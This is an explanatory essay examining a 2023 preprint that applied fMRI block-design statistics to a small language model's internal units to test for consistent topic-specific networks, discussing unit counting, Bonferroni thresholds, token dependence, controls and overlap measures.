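# Does a language model use the same units for the same topic each time? Repeated runs, comparisons between topics, and held-out runs

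## The experiment and the argument built on it

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, hundreds of thousands at each step even in a small model, and their values change with the text. Interpretability researchers try to find out what these numbers track. They would like to know, for example, whether a field of knowledge has numbers of its own, so that the same ones change whenever the text is about fossils and different ones change when it is about X-rays. In *On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks*, four medical imaging researchers (Nencka, Muftuler and colleagues, 2023) applied the methods of their field to this question. They treated a small language model like a volunteer in a brain scanner, gave it prompts on five academic fields, and looked for the numbers that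 responded to each one.

Suppose that one of these numbers jumps when the prompt is about trilobites. It may track paleontology, but it could also track animals, Latin names, the phrase "million years", or some accident of that prompt that no other prompt about fossils shares. We can't distinguish these possibilities from a single observation, and a hundred observations may not help if they all come from the same kind of text.

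Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran into this problem with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They fed it questions from the website Quora and picked out the sentences that produced the highest values of one number, neuron 221 of the last layer. Those sentences asked about the meaning of songs. When they used passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences for the same neuron described historical events and opened with a date. The top sentences from novels described people pulling documents and business cards out of briefcases and pockets. Across four collections of text, the neurons they examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. If the researchers had used only one collection, they would have taken the pattern they found there for the neuron's meaning, so they advise others to test on several.

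For the fossil question, that advice means testing whether the same numbers respond again to new prompts on the same topic, and whether they stay unchanged for prompts on other topics. Nencka and colleagues did both in their experiment.

### Tokens, layers and units

The 2023 study used Galactica-125M, the small version of a science model from Meta AI. The model handles text in pieces called tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) split every number into its digits, so 737612.62 becomes nine tokens, counting the decimal point. A copy of the small model's configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

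The calculation runs in stages, called layers, and the same file lists twelve of them. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token and outputs a new list, which goes to the next layer. One step within a layer, attention, lets the numbers at one token depend on the tokens before it. Other steps work on each token's list separately. Here, a unit is one number that a part of the model outputs at each token. Nencka and colleagues call this a "layer output value" and recorded 259,744 of them per token.

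Galactica-125M has about 125 million weights, which are multipliers set during training that stay the same for every prompt. Units are easy to confuse with weights, but the model computes the values of its units by applying the weights to a particular text.

To write, the model processes the prompt and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Generating ten tokens therefore takes ten rounds of calculation and gives ten readings of every unit. In order, a unit's readings form a time series measured in tokens instead of seconds, which makes the comparison with brain scanning possible.

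### The block design

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly. Active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood, and the scanner detects the change in oxygenation in each of tens of thousands of tiny cubes of tissue, called voxels. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*, describe the standard way to find which voxels are involved in a task. A volunteer alternates between the task and a baseline, such as finger-tapping and lying still, usually for 20 to 40 seconds each. In a voxel involved in finger-tapping, the signal rises when each task block begins, stays up, and falls back during rest. The change is typically less than one per cent of the baseline signal, so researchers repeat the cycle to distinguish it from noise.

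The analyst then fits a regression to each voxel on its own:

Y = Xβ + ε

Y is the voxel's recorded signal over time, and X is the pattern the signal would follow if the voxel responded to the task. The weight β measures how strongly the signal follows that pattern, and ε is the remainder. If β is further from zero than chance would plausibly allow, the voxel counts as active. The published picture is a map of the active voxels.

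Nencka and colleagues swapped the volunteer for the model, the voxel for the unit and the finger-tapping for prompts on a topic. Their regression is about as simple as one can be. For a unit with value y at token t,

y(t) = b₀ + b₁x(t) + e(t)

where x(t) is 0 if the token belongs to a baseline block and 1 if it belongs to a topic block. With only two kinds of block, b₀ comes out as the unit's average over the baseline tokens, and b₁ as the gap between its topic average and its baseline average. The unit counts as active for the topic if that gap clears a strict statistical threshold.

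In some ways the method suits a model better than a brain. Koc and colleagues report that the blood signal peaks four to six seconds after neurons fire and takes 12 to 20 seconds to settle, so an analyst has to stretch and delay the expected pattern before comparing it with the recording. A model's units have no such lag. Each unit also gives its own reading, whereas a voxel combines thousands of neurons with blood vessels and other tissue. Every unit can be inspected, while a scanner loses signal near the sinuses and ear canals and picks up breathing, heartbeat and small head movements. Volunteers also get tired. Nencka and colleagues make the points about blood flow and averaging themselves, but add that attention ties each token to the ones before it, so neighbouring readings in the series may not be independent.

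The analogy also fails for the baseline. A volunteer can lie still and do nothing in particular, but a language model has no such state, because without text there is no calculation to record. Nencka and colleagues therefore used prompts on miscellaneous other subjects as the baseline. An active unit is one whose average on paleontology differs from its average on those prompts. This is a weaker claim than the word "active" suggests, and how much weaker depends on the subjects those prompts covered.

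Repetition also serves a different purpose here than in brain research. Brain researchers scan a group of people because brains differ, and they scan one person repeatedly because the recording is noisy. The 2023 study uses one model throughout, which makes it a study of a single participant, and it has no scanner noise because the same text put through the same weights gives the same values. If different units are active in two runs on one topic, the difference must come from the text, meaning the prompts and the words the model added to them. Repeated runs therefore test whether a result carries over from one set of prompts to another, which the result for neuron 221 failed to do.

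### Materials and procedure

Galactica is an unusual model to start from because 83 per cent of the 106 billion tokens Taylor and colleagues trained it on came from scientific papers, and one per cent came from general web pages. The largest version has 120 billion weights, almost a thousand times as many as the one in the study. Nencka and colleagues chose the small version because it has fewer units to record, and they ran it on a single server without a graphics processor.

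The five topics were political science, medical imaging, paleontology, archeology and pathology. For each topic, the researchers asked GPT-4 to write 100 short prompts and listed the subtopics to cover. The paleontology prompts had to cover fossilization, types of fossils, evolutionary biology, methods, mass extinctions and ancient environments. The archeology subtopics included field survey, excavation, dating methods, and the analysis of stone tools and pottery. Those for pathology included biopsies, the staining of samples, forensics and cancer. Each request also told GPT-4 not to use any word more than ten times in a set of 100 prompts, presumably so that a recurring word would not be mistaken for a topic.

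The five fields include two related pairs. Medical imaging and pathology are both used in diagnosis, and paleontology and archeology both involve digging things up and dating them. Political science is not closely related to any of the others. If the units used depend on subject matter, related fields should share more of them than unrelated fields do.

For the baseline, GPT-4 wrote six more sets of 100 prompts on any subjects except the five. The paper reproduces these instructions but not the resulting prompts, which matters because every comparison uses the baseline. All five topics would differ from the baseline just by being academic if GPT-4 filled those sets with cooking and football, but not if it filled them with chemistry and linguistics.

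Each experiment paired one kind of prompt with one baseline set:

| Experiment | "On" blocks | "Off" blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Political science | Baseline set 1 |
| 2 | Medical imaging | Baseline set 2 |
| 3 | Paleontology | Baseline set 3 |
| 4 | Archeology | Baseline set 4 |
| 5 | Pathology | Baseline set 5 |
| 6 | Strings of random words | Baseline set 6 |
| 7 | Baseline set 1 | Baseline set 2 |

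The last two experiments are controls. In the seventh, both kinds of block hold miscellaneous prompts, so there is no topic and a sound method should find almost nothing. The sixth uses strings of random words from a freely available language toolkit. These strings have no topic, but they also have no grammar, while the baseline prompts have both. A unit that is sensitive to whether text makes sense could therefore show up as active in the sixth experiment even if the method is sound.

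Each experiment alternated between eleven baseline blocks and ten topic blocks, starting and ending with a baseline block. A block consisted of one prompt and the tokens the model generated after it, ten at most. One experiment yielded up to 210 readings of each unit, 110 from baseline blocks and 100 from topic blocks. Each prompt went to the model in a separate call, so a block on mass extinctions should not affect the next block, which is hard to ensure in brain studies.

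The study had five runs of seven experiments each, with different prompts in each run. In total, it comprised 735 blocks and at most 7,350 generated tokens, a small amount of text by the standards of the field. The results for each topic are based on ten prompts per run.

Nencka and colleagues compared the active units for different topics within a single run, and for the same topic across runs. They then set one run aside and built a template for each topic from the units that were active for that topic in at least three of the other four runs. Finally, they tested whether the active units in the held-out run matched the template for the right topic.

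### The argument in three premises

The authors do not number their premises, but their case comes down to this:

1. One topic recruits largely the same units in different runs.
2. Different topics in one run recruit largely different units.
3. Templates from some runs identify the topic of another run.

Therefore the model has consistent, topic-specific functional networks.

A functional network here means the set of units that are active for one topic. The term comes from brain research and suggests that the units are connected, but the experiment does not trace connections between them.

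On the first premise, Nencka and colleagues report that two runs on the same topic share many more active units than two topics in the same run do. On the second, they find a small overlap between topics, which is largest between medical imaging and pathology. On the third, they match each experiment in the held-out run to the template that has the largest share of its units active, and this identifies the correct topic for all five fields. The two controls activated few units, and none recurred often enough to enter a template.

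The argument needs both of the first two premises because each comparison rules out a different kind of unit. A unit that reacts strongly to one prompt about trilobites might clear the threshold in a single run, since one prompt can supply a tenth of the topic readings, but it would drop out in the next run, where the prompts are new. A unit that reacts to any academic prose would turn up in run after run, but it would also turn up for pathology and political science, so the comparison between topics would rule it out. A unit that reacts only to paleontology passes both tests, but so does a unit that reacts to the word "fossil", provided the word appears in enough of the prompts each time.

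The third premise adds less than it may seem to, because it draws on the same five runs as the first two, and if runs on the same topic overlap more than runs on different topics, matching a new run to the nearest template will tend to work. It does add a test that the method could have clearly failed, since a guess about the topic of the held-out prompts is either right or wrong. With overlap counts, readers have to decide how large is large enough.

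The premises all concern which units respond to a topic. A unit may respond without the model relying on it, so the premises don't establish what the units do. This matters for three uses of the result that Nencka and colleagues suggest but did not try. The first is to watch a network associated with bad behaviour and stop or restart the model when that network becomes active. The second is to find the units that accompany a persistent error and retrain only the connections involved. The third is to remove everything outside a topic's network, leaving a smaller model for that topic alone. The first could work with only a reliable correlation. The other two assume that the units in a network produce the error or handle the topic, and that the rest can be left unchanged or removed.

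Nencka and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, meant as much to show that brain-imaging tools can be run on a language model as to settle anything about paleontology. Part of the method's appeal for them is its simplicity, since a reader can check a regression with one yes-or-no variable by hand. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had recently trained a second neural network to find meaningful groups of units, and Nencka and colleagues object that such methods replace one opaque system with another.

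### Standing of the study

The paper by Nencka and colleagues is a preprint, submitted on 17 November 2023. Its public record lists a single version and no journal reference. No one, including the four authors, appears to have published a replication or direct follow-up since.

The authors acknowledge model size as a limitation. They estimate that Galactica-125M was two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the best models of 2023. They see no theoretical obstacle to applying the method to a larger model, and that seems right, because the regression treats each unit separately and the work can be divided among many machines. But even if the method works on a larger model, the finding might not hold there. A model with far more units might keep its topics further apart, or it might spread each topic so thinly that no unit clears the threshold.

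The closest later work gives some reason to worry about this. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) also used a technique from brain imaging, though a different one, and they do not cite the 2023 study. Instead of alternating blocks, they recorded units while three models processed news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code. They then used independent component analysis, a statistical procedure that uses no information about the texts' topics, to sort the units into groups that rise and fall together. They derived ten templates from 100 samples of each kind of text and looked for the same groups in further samples. Two groups counted as a match if they shared more than a fifth of all the units found in either.

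In GPT-2, Liu and colleagues found matches for 39 of the 40 pairings of a template with a kind of text. The version they used has 9,216 units of the kind they recorded, in twelve layers of 768, and Hugging Face's file lists the same number and width of layers for Galactica-125M. So groups of units recur when the input changes in a model with much the same dimensions as the one in the 2023 study. But recurrence is only the argument's first premise. Liu and colleagues also observed that different kinds of text can produce similar groups, as one would expect if the units do some general job whatever the subject.

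The larger models had fewer matches. Qwen2.5-3B, with about three billion weights, had them for 17 of the 40 pairings, and ChatGLM3-6B, with about six billion, for only six. Liu and colleagues think a larger model divides its functions more finely, so ten groups are too few to capture them and short texts supply too little data to find more. They therefore do not conclude that larger models lack such groups. Their explanation may be true, but they offer it as an assumption, and the three models differ in training and design as well as size.

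## What counts as a unit, and when a unit is active

All three premises are about how many active units recur from run to run and how many two topics share. They therefore depend on which numbers Nencka and colleagues counted as units and how far a unit's average had to move before they called it active.

### What the 259,744 units are

Software for neural networks builds a model from modules, which are components that take in some numbers and output others. A layer is a module, and it contains smaller modules, such as the one that performs attention. Nencka and colleagues attached a hook, a small function that can copy a module's output, to every module in Galactica-125M. A hook runs each time its module has computed an output, according to PyTorch's reference page *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*. The researchers report a total of 259,744 values per token but don't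 break it down by module.

The total is more informative than it looks. Galactica-125M ends each round of calculation with a score for every one of the 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and it represents each token by lists of 768 numbers, a width that Taylor and colleagues report alongside the twelve layers. If we subtract two copies of the vocabulary from the total, the remainder is an exact multiple of the width:

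259,744 − 2 × 50,000 = 159,744 = 208 × 768

Subtracting any other number of copies, from none to five, leaves a number that 768 does not divide.

The next step is to check whether the model really outputs 208 such lists. Hugging Face's page for Galactica-125M loads it with code written for OPT, another family of language models from Meta, and Hugging Face's configuration file names the same code. A copy of that code, Hugging Face's *opt-2b7 / modeling_opt.py* (2022), is probably newer than the version the researchers ran, but its modules add up to the right total:

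| What the hooks would record | Values per token |
|---|---|
| Attention queries, keys and values | 12 × 3 × 768 = 27,648 |
| Attention output, twice | 12 × 2 × 768 = 18,432 |
| Rescaled lists, two per layer | 12 × 2 × 768 = 18,432 |
| Feed-forward neurons, before and after the activation function | 12 × 2 × 3,072 = 73,728 |
| Feed-forward output | 12 × 768 = 9,216 |
| Layer output | 12 × 768 = 9,216 |
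| Token embedding and position embedding | 2 × 768 = 1,536 |
| Final rescaled list, twice | 2 × 768 = 1,536 |
| Next-token scores, twice | 2 × 50,000 = 100,000 |
| Total | 259,744 |

Attention uses lists called queries, keys and values to determine which earlier tokens to draw on and what to take from them. The feed-forward part of a layer expands a token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a fixed curve called the activation function to each, and compresses the result back to 768. Before the first layer, the model looks up two lists called embeddings, one for the token and one for its position in the text.

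The match depends on two details of the code. The program bypasses a wrapper module around the layers when it generates text, so a hook on that module would never run. If it did run, it would add another 768 values and the totals would no longer match. The copy also contains a rewritten position embedding with one extra module, and the sum matches only with the original version, which the file keeps as a comment. The breakdown is therefore an inference from a total, and Nencka and colleagues do not confirm it. Still, a wrong breakdown would be unlikely to match the total exactly.

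If the inference is right, 100,000 of the units, or 38 per cent, are next-token scores. The hooks record each score twice, once as the output of the module that computes the scores and once as the output of the whole model. A language model should score "fossil" higher after a prompt about trilobites than after one about football, because it was trained to predict words that fit the text. If that score clears the threshold, it becomes part of the "paleontology network". Part of the network could then be fossil words becoming more likely, which anyone could see from the model's output.

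A score can rise enough to count as active without making its word more likely. The program calculates probabilities from the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to all 50,000 scores leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The scores also change together because, in the code, each one is a weighted sum of the same 768 numbers, the final rescaled list. One change in that list can therefore shift thousands of scores at once. Nencka and colleagues observe that topics differ considerably in how many units they activate, and suggest that some functional networks extend over more units than others. If the units include the scores, there is a simpler explanation. One topic might shift the final list in a direction that affects the scores of more tokens than another topic does, even if the model spreads both topics equally widely across its layers.

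The hooks also record the next-token scores, the attention output of every layer and the final rescaled list twice each, so 59,984 units, or 23 per cent of the total, are exact copies of other units. A copy is active whenever its original is, so it adds no evidence, but it increases the size of a network and the number of units two networks share. Dividing the overlap by the size of a network doesn't fully correct for this, because a shared next-token score still counts twice as much as a shared feed-forward neuron.

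A few of the remaining units depend only on which token the model has just read (the 768 values of the token embedding) or on how far into the text that token is (the 768 values of the position embedding). If GPT-4 happened to write longer prompts for pathology than for the baseline, some of the position values could be active for pathology even though they contain no information about any subject.

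The networks may well include thousands of units deep inside the model, and none of this shows that they consist mainly of scores and copies. The published diagrams give counts of active units without sorting them by module. Sorting them would show whether most are scores and copies. Without the scores and copies, 149,760 distinct values remain, still plenty for a study of this kind.

Other researchers have chosen narrower sets of units. Liu and colleagues, for example, recorded 9,216 units in GPT-2 before sorting them into groups. A study of Galactica-125M would have 36,864 units if it used the feed-forward neurons after the activation function, or 9,216 if it used the layer outputs. Counts of active units are therefore not comparable between studies that use different sets.

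### The threshold for one unit

The regression gives each unit an effect b₁, the gap between its topic average and its baseline average. To judge whether this gap differs from zero, an analyst divides it by its standard error, which is the amount the estimate would typically vary from one sample of tokens to the next. With 110 baseline tokens and 100 topic tokens, and on the assumption that the tokens are independent, this gives

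z = b₁ / (s × √(1/110 + 1/100)) = b₁ / 0.138s

where s is the standard deviation of the unit's values around its two averages. Only the ratio of b₁ to s matters. A unit that moves from 0.01 to 0.02 can be active if it is steady enough, while a unit with large values throughout is inactive if they are equally large in both kinds of block.

A larger z means a smaller p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the topic made no difference. A researcher testing a single unit might accept a p-value below 0.05. Applied to 259,744 units with no real differences, that threshold would label about 13,000 of them active, and even a threshold of 0.0001 would label about 26. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a famous example of this problem from brain scanning. Researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it pictures of people in social situations and,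 using the standard analyses of the time, found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions.

Nencka and colleagues guarded against this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. They report a "Bonferroni corrected" threshold of 0.0001. The natural reading is that 0.0001 is the error rate for the whole family of units in one experiment, so each unit must reach

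p < 0.0001 / 259,744 ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰

That corresponds to about 6.3 standard errors on the normal curve, counting gaps in both directions. The correction works because the probability of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the probabilities of each error. This holds even when the units are related, as these certainly are. The duplicates make the threshold a little stricter than necessary, but counting each value once would lower it only from 6.26 standard errors to 6.22.

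The smallest gap that counts is 6.3 times 0.138, or about 0.87 standard deviations. This is a substantial difference, but the topic and baseline values still overlap a good deal. If the values follow bell curves and a unit barely clears the threshold, a randomly chosen topic token has a higher value than a randomly chosen baseline token about 73 per cent of the time. The switching between topic and baseline accounts for about 16 per cent of the variation in such a unit, so a unit can be active for paleontology even though most of its variation comes from something else. Nencka and colleagues plot one active unit in which the topic blocks stand out, and they note that its values still vary considerably from token to token.

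A unit can't pass the threshold by jumping very high for a single prompt about trilobites, because the jump also increases the unit's standard deviation. With ten full blocks, a jump for one prompt can't raise z above 3.5, however high the unit goes. The limit is 5.2 for two such prompts and 6.8 for three. To qualify, a unit must therefore respond to something in at least three of the ten topic prompts, or in the tokens that the model generated after them.

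Nencka and colleagues do not say whether a unit counts as active when its value falls. Such a unit probably does count, because the usual p-value for a regression does not depend on direction. In that case, a unit whose value falls for paleontology is part of the paleontology network, although one could just as well call it a unit for something in the baseline prompts. A unit that rises for medical imaging and falls for pathology would also belong to both networks, even though its values distinguish the two fields.

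They also don't say which token's values they kept when the model first read a prompt. Each module outputs a list of values for every token, but the total of 259,744 covers only one token. They probably used the last token, because the model computes the next-token scores from it.

### Why ten tokens are not ten observations

The formula for z assumes that the 210 tokens are independent, but they come from only 21 prompts. Suppose one archeology prompt is about Roman coins. The ten tokens generated from it all attend to that prompt, so a unit that is sensitive to money may stay high for all of them. Those ten readings would provide little more evidence about archeology than one reading.

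Statisticians measure this with the correlation ρ between readings from the same prompt. If ρ is 0, the readings are independent, and if it is 1, they are identical. For m readings per prompt, the variance of an average is larger than the independent formula implies by a factor known as the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten tokens per prompt and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The true standard error is therefore √5.5, or about 2.3, times the one in the formula, so a nominal z of 6.3 is really 2.7. A value that large arises by chance in about 0.8 per cent of units, or about 2,100 of the 259,744.

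| Correlation ρ | Independent readings that 210 tokens are worth | What a nominal 6.3 is worth | Units active by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 210 | 6.3 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 111 | 4.5 | 1 or 2 |
| 0.3 | 57 | 3.3 | about 300 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 2.7 | about 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 23 | 2.1 | about 10,000 |

These figures are rough because they assume that every unit has the same ρ and that no unit really differs between topic and baseline. Nencka and colleagues do not estimate ρ, and their regression does not account for it. ρ must also vary between units. The token embedding changes with every word, so its correlation is probably low, while units in later layers may follow the subject of the prompt for the whole block.

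A false positive of this kind is a wrong conclusion drawn from a correct measurement. The unit's activation was higher on the archeology tokens because the ten archeology prompts happened to mention money more often than the eleven baseline prompts did. That doesn't show that the unit responds to archeology, since ten other archeology prompts might not mention money at all.

### What the two controls rule out

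Comparing one baseline set with another directly checks whether dependence between tokens produces false positives. This experiment has the same 21 blocks and the same dependence between tokens, but no topic, so any false positives it causes should appear here too, and they can be counted without knowing ρ. Nencka and colleagues found few active units, and the template was empty. This is the best available answer to the concern about dependence, since thousands of active units would have been hard to overlook.

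If anything, the comparison between baseline sets should overstate the problem. Both sets cover miscellaneous subjects, so their prompts differ more from one another than ten prompts on pathology do, and the averages of the two sets can differ more by chance.

The low counts in single runs are much stronger evidence of a low false-positive rate than the empty templates are, because an empty template would be unsurprising even if the rate were high. Suppose that 2,000 of the 259,744 units were active by chance in every run, with a different random selection each time. A particular unit would then have about a two in a million chance of being active in at least three of four runs, so the expected number of such units across the whole set would be about 0.5.

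If chance puts less than one unit into a control template, it should put about as few into a template for paleontology. Dependence between tokens can enlarge the networks from single runs, and therefore the overlaps that Nencka and colleagues counted, but it can hardly affect the templates. So a unit in a template almost certainly responds to something that the topic prompts of several runs have in common.

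The prompts in a topic set may have something in common besides the topic. GPT-4 wrote all six baseline sets in reply to one request, but wrote each topic set in reply to a separate request. The baseline sets are therefore probably similar in length, phrasing and difficulty. If the topic prompts differ from all of them in one of these respects, units that respond to that difference will be active for the topic and recur in every run, but comparing two baseline sets won't reveal them.

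*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues more generally that researchers should test their findings against explicit alternative accounts of what the network computes, as well as measuring how much the results vary with the sample of inputs. Its examples include methods that give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

The strings of random words come closer to testing whether style or length, rather than topic, activates units. They lack grammar and may well differ from the baseline prompts in length, but they also activated few units. This suggests that a difference in form alone does not push many units over the threshold, which makes it somewhat less likely that the style and length of the topic prompts explain their active units.

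The low count for random strings of words is also rather odd, because the strings all make no sense, and one would expect a language model to process them differently from sensible prompts in every run. Nencka and colleagues call the count unsurprising, presumably because random strings have no topic. A possible explanation is that each string affects the units differently. The units' values would then vary widely, and a large standard deviation makes the threshold harder to reach. If so, the method mainly detects sets of prompts with similar content and can miss a real difference when the prompts in a set have little else in common. A low count in a control would then partly reflect low sensitivity, as well as a low rate of false positives.

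### One value per prompt

The simplest way to deal with dependence is to average each unit's readings over a block. Each experiment then gives 21 values per unit, eleven for the baseline and ten for the topic, and each value comes from a separate prompt. A mixed model does much the same within a regression, by adding a term for the prompt:

y(i, j) = b₀ + b₁x(j) + u(j) + e(i, j)

Here j is the prompt and i is the token within it. The term u(j) captures anything that raises or lowers the unit's activation across a whole prompt, such as the Roman coins, and e(i, j) captures the remaining variation between tokens. When all blocks have the same number of tokens, the two methods test the topic effect in the same way. The mixed model is useful when the language model stops early in some blocks, because it gives a block of four tokens less weight than a block of ten.

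With either method, probably very few units in this study would have passed the same Bonferroni threshold. The estimate of a unit's spread is itself uncertain with only 21 values, so a unit would need a gap of almost twelve standard errors, or about five standard deviations of the prompt averages. The original analysis could use such a strict threshold with so few prompts only because it counted every token as a separate observation.

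More prompts would solve the problem. Pooling all five runs would give 50 topic prompts and 55 baseline prompts, which would lower the required gap to about 1.4 standard deviations of the prompt averages. Pooling would leave no separate runs to compare, but GPT-4 wrote 100 prompts for each topic and the study used only half of them, so the full set would be enough for two large runs.

A permutation test would work with the original runs. The analyst shuffles the labels "topic" and "baseline" among the 21 prompts, keeping each prompt's tokens together, then recalculates z for every unit and records the largest absolute z in the model. Repeating this many times shows how large that maximum tends to be when the labels are random. A unit counts as active only if its absolute z in the real data exceeds a level that the maximum reaches once in 10,000 shuffles. There are 352,716 ways to choose which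 ten of the 21 prompts have the topic label, more than enough for that error rate. The shuffled data contain the same correlated tokens, duplicate units and linked scores as the real data, so the threshold accounts for them without an estimate of ρ.

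## Reproducibility across runs

If Galactica-125M has units for paleontology, most units active for one set of paleontology prompts should also be active for another. To check this, Nencka and colleagues counted the active units that two runs of the same experiment had in common and showed the results in Venn diagrams. For each topic, the two runs shared many active units, and this overlap was "much greater" than the overlap between different topics in a single run. The overlap was not total, which the researchers attributed to differences between the prompts.

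The unit counts appear only in the diagrams, and the researchers don't express the overlap across runs as a fraction of the size of the networks. To interpret the result, we need to know what changed between the runs and how much overlap to expect if the units had nothing to do with the topic.

### What changes between runs

Repeating an experiment on a language model can give different results because of random noise, new prompts, or a different trained model.

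The model's calculation involves no randomness, but the choice of the next token can. Some programs follow a fixed rule, such as always taking the most probable token, while others draw a token at random, weighted by probability. Nencka and colleagues do not state which method they used. They mention restarting a model with "a different random state", but only as a way to get better output in a future application. If they drew tokens at random, the same prompt could lead to different text in another run. The first of a block's ten readings would stay the same, because the model computes it from the prompt alone, but the other nine could change.

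If the model always produced the most probable token, running the same ten paleontology prompts again with the same baseline prompts would give every unit the same values as before. The same units would be active, so the overlap would be 100 per cent. The overlap would also be 100 per cent for ten randomly chosen prompts on unrelated topics, provided they activated any units at all. Repeating a measurement in a brain scanner is useful because a result that came from noise will probably disappear, but a model run this way has no noise, so repeating the run also reproduces accidental results.

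Using new prompts in each run avoids this problem. However, GPT-4 wrote all the paleontology prompts in one reply, so any phrasing it tended to repeat there could appear in every run.

The researchers don't describe how they divided the prompts between runs, which could also matter. GPT-4 may have worked through the requested subtopics in order, from fossilization to ancient environments. If each run then took the next ten prompts on the list, the runs would have covered different parts of paleontology, and a large overlap would be more impressive than if each run had a mixture of subtopics.

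The baseline prompts changed between runs too, but each topic kept its own baseline set. Paleontology was always compared with set 3 and archeology with set 4. If set 3 contained many prompts about cooking, units that respond to cooking could differ between the paleontology and baseline blocks in every run, and they would look like a stable part of the paleontology network. If set 4 contained few such prompts, those units would also be missing from the archeology network. This probably explains little of the result, because comparing baseline sets 1 and 2 activated few units. GPT-4 wrote all six sets in the same reply, so the others probably differ from one another about as little as those two do.

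Every run used the same trained model, Galactica-125M. Training normally starts from random weights, so if Meta AI had trained the model a second time, the second version could have used its units quite differently. Nencka and colleagues could not have compared the two versions by listing active units, because rearranging the neurons within a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what a model writes, so the 500th neuron in one version has no natural counterpart in the other.

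### Measuring overlap

A raw count of shared units is hard to interpret without the size of the networks. Sharing 2,000 units would be a lot for two networks of 2,500 and little for two networks of 50,000. Researchers commonly use one of two ratios. For networks A and B,

Dice = 2 × (units in both) / (units in A + units in B)

Jaccard = (units in both) / (units in at least one)

Dice and Jaccard both range from 0, for networks with no units in common, to 1, for identical networks. If two networks are the same size, Dice is the fraction of each network's units that also appear in the other. Jaccard is lower than Dice for any partial overlap and can be calculated as Jaccard = Dice / (2 − Dice).

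Say that each run finds 5,000 active units. Two random selections of that size from 259,744 units would share about

5,000 × 5,000 / 259,744 ≈ 96

which gives a Dice of 0.02. Now suppose instead that 7,143 units really respond to paleontology and that each run detects any one of them with a probability of 0.7. Each run finds 5,000 of them, and two runs share 0.7 × 0.7 × 7,143, or 3,500. Dice is then 0.7. The two runs find 6,500 different units between them, so Jaccard is about 0.54.

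In this example, three in ten of the units detected in one run are not detected in the next, although the same 7,143 units respond to paleontology throughout. Incomplete overlap may therefore occur only because one run with ten topic prompts is too short to detect them all, so it doesn't show that different prompts engage different units.

False positives also lower the overlap. If 2,000 of the 5,000 active units in each run were false positives caused by the particular prompts, and each run detected the real units with the same probability of 0.7, Dice would fall to about 0.42 and Jaccard to 0.27. A published Dice value would have helped readers judge the individual runs, though it could not have distinguished missed units from false positives.

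### How the threshold and network size affect overlap

The threshold is strict, so a run can miss a unit that really responds. With the cut-off at about 6.3 standard errors, a unit at 6.4 in one run and 6.2 in the next responds almost identically in both but counts as active only in the first.

The table shows roughly how often a unit would pass, depending on its average distance from zero over many runs. The middle column assumes tokens are independent. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between tokens from the same prompt, which makes the results vary more from run to run.

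| Average z over many runs | Passes if tokens are independent | Passes if correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 16% | 33% |
| 6.3 | 50% | 50% |
| 7.3 | 84% | 67% |
| 8.3 | 98% | 80% |
| 10.3 | nearly 100% | 96% |

If every unit in a network had the same average z, the expected Dice overlap between two runs would be the percentage in the table. Two researchers could therefore report very different overlaps for the same model and prompts if they used different thresholds. They could avoid this by correlating the z-values of all 259,744 units between two runs, which requires no threshold.

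Dice also depends on the size of the networks. Two random networks of 50,000 units would share about 9,600, giving a Dice of 0.19, compared with 0.02 for networks of 5,000. Unequal sizes lower the maximum possible Dice. A network of 2,000 units that lies wholly inside one of 20,000 has a Dice of only 0.18. Some topics activate many more units than others, so unequal sizes could explain part of the low overlap between topics. Networks from two runs on the same topic are presumably closer in size.

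### Why 96 shared units is the wrong benchmark

The figure of 96 does not account for two properties of language models. Some units are more likely than others to be active by accident, and one active unit can make others more likely to be active.

Units whose values barely change within a block are much more likely than others to pass the threshold by accident. Such a unit can pass in several runs, each time for a different reason. If all the accidental activations came from the most susceptible tenth of the units, two networks of 5,000 units would share about 960 on average, ten times as many as if all units were equally susceptible.

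Units also vary together in groups, as the next-token scores do. Grouping doesn't raise the average overlap, but it makes large overlaps much more common. In an extreme case, the units might form 260 groups of about 1,000, with all the units in a group active together or not at all. A network of 5,000 units would then consist of five groups. Most pairs of random networks would share no units, but about one pair in eleven would share at least 1,000. Under the simple calculation, the count would rarely differ from 96 by more than about 30, so an overlap of 1,000 would seem far too large to be due to chance.

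The overlap between topics is a much better benchmark, because it comes from the same model, with the same duplicate values, linked scores and susceptible units. If these caused the overlap between two paleontology runs, paleontology and political science should overlap about as much. Nencka and colleagues found that they don't, which makes their result fairly convincing even without a Dice value or a significance test. The recurring units must respond to something that prompts on one topic share and prompts on other topics mostly lack.

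### Ten prompts as a sample of a topic

In brain research, the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy is the error of treating a handful of stimuli as if they were a whole category. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, took the term from psycholinguistics, where researchers had raised the problem decades earlier. They imagine two titles for the same paper. One reports that a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". The other reports that it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second title, but the usual analysis supports only the first.

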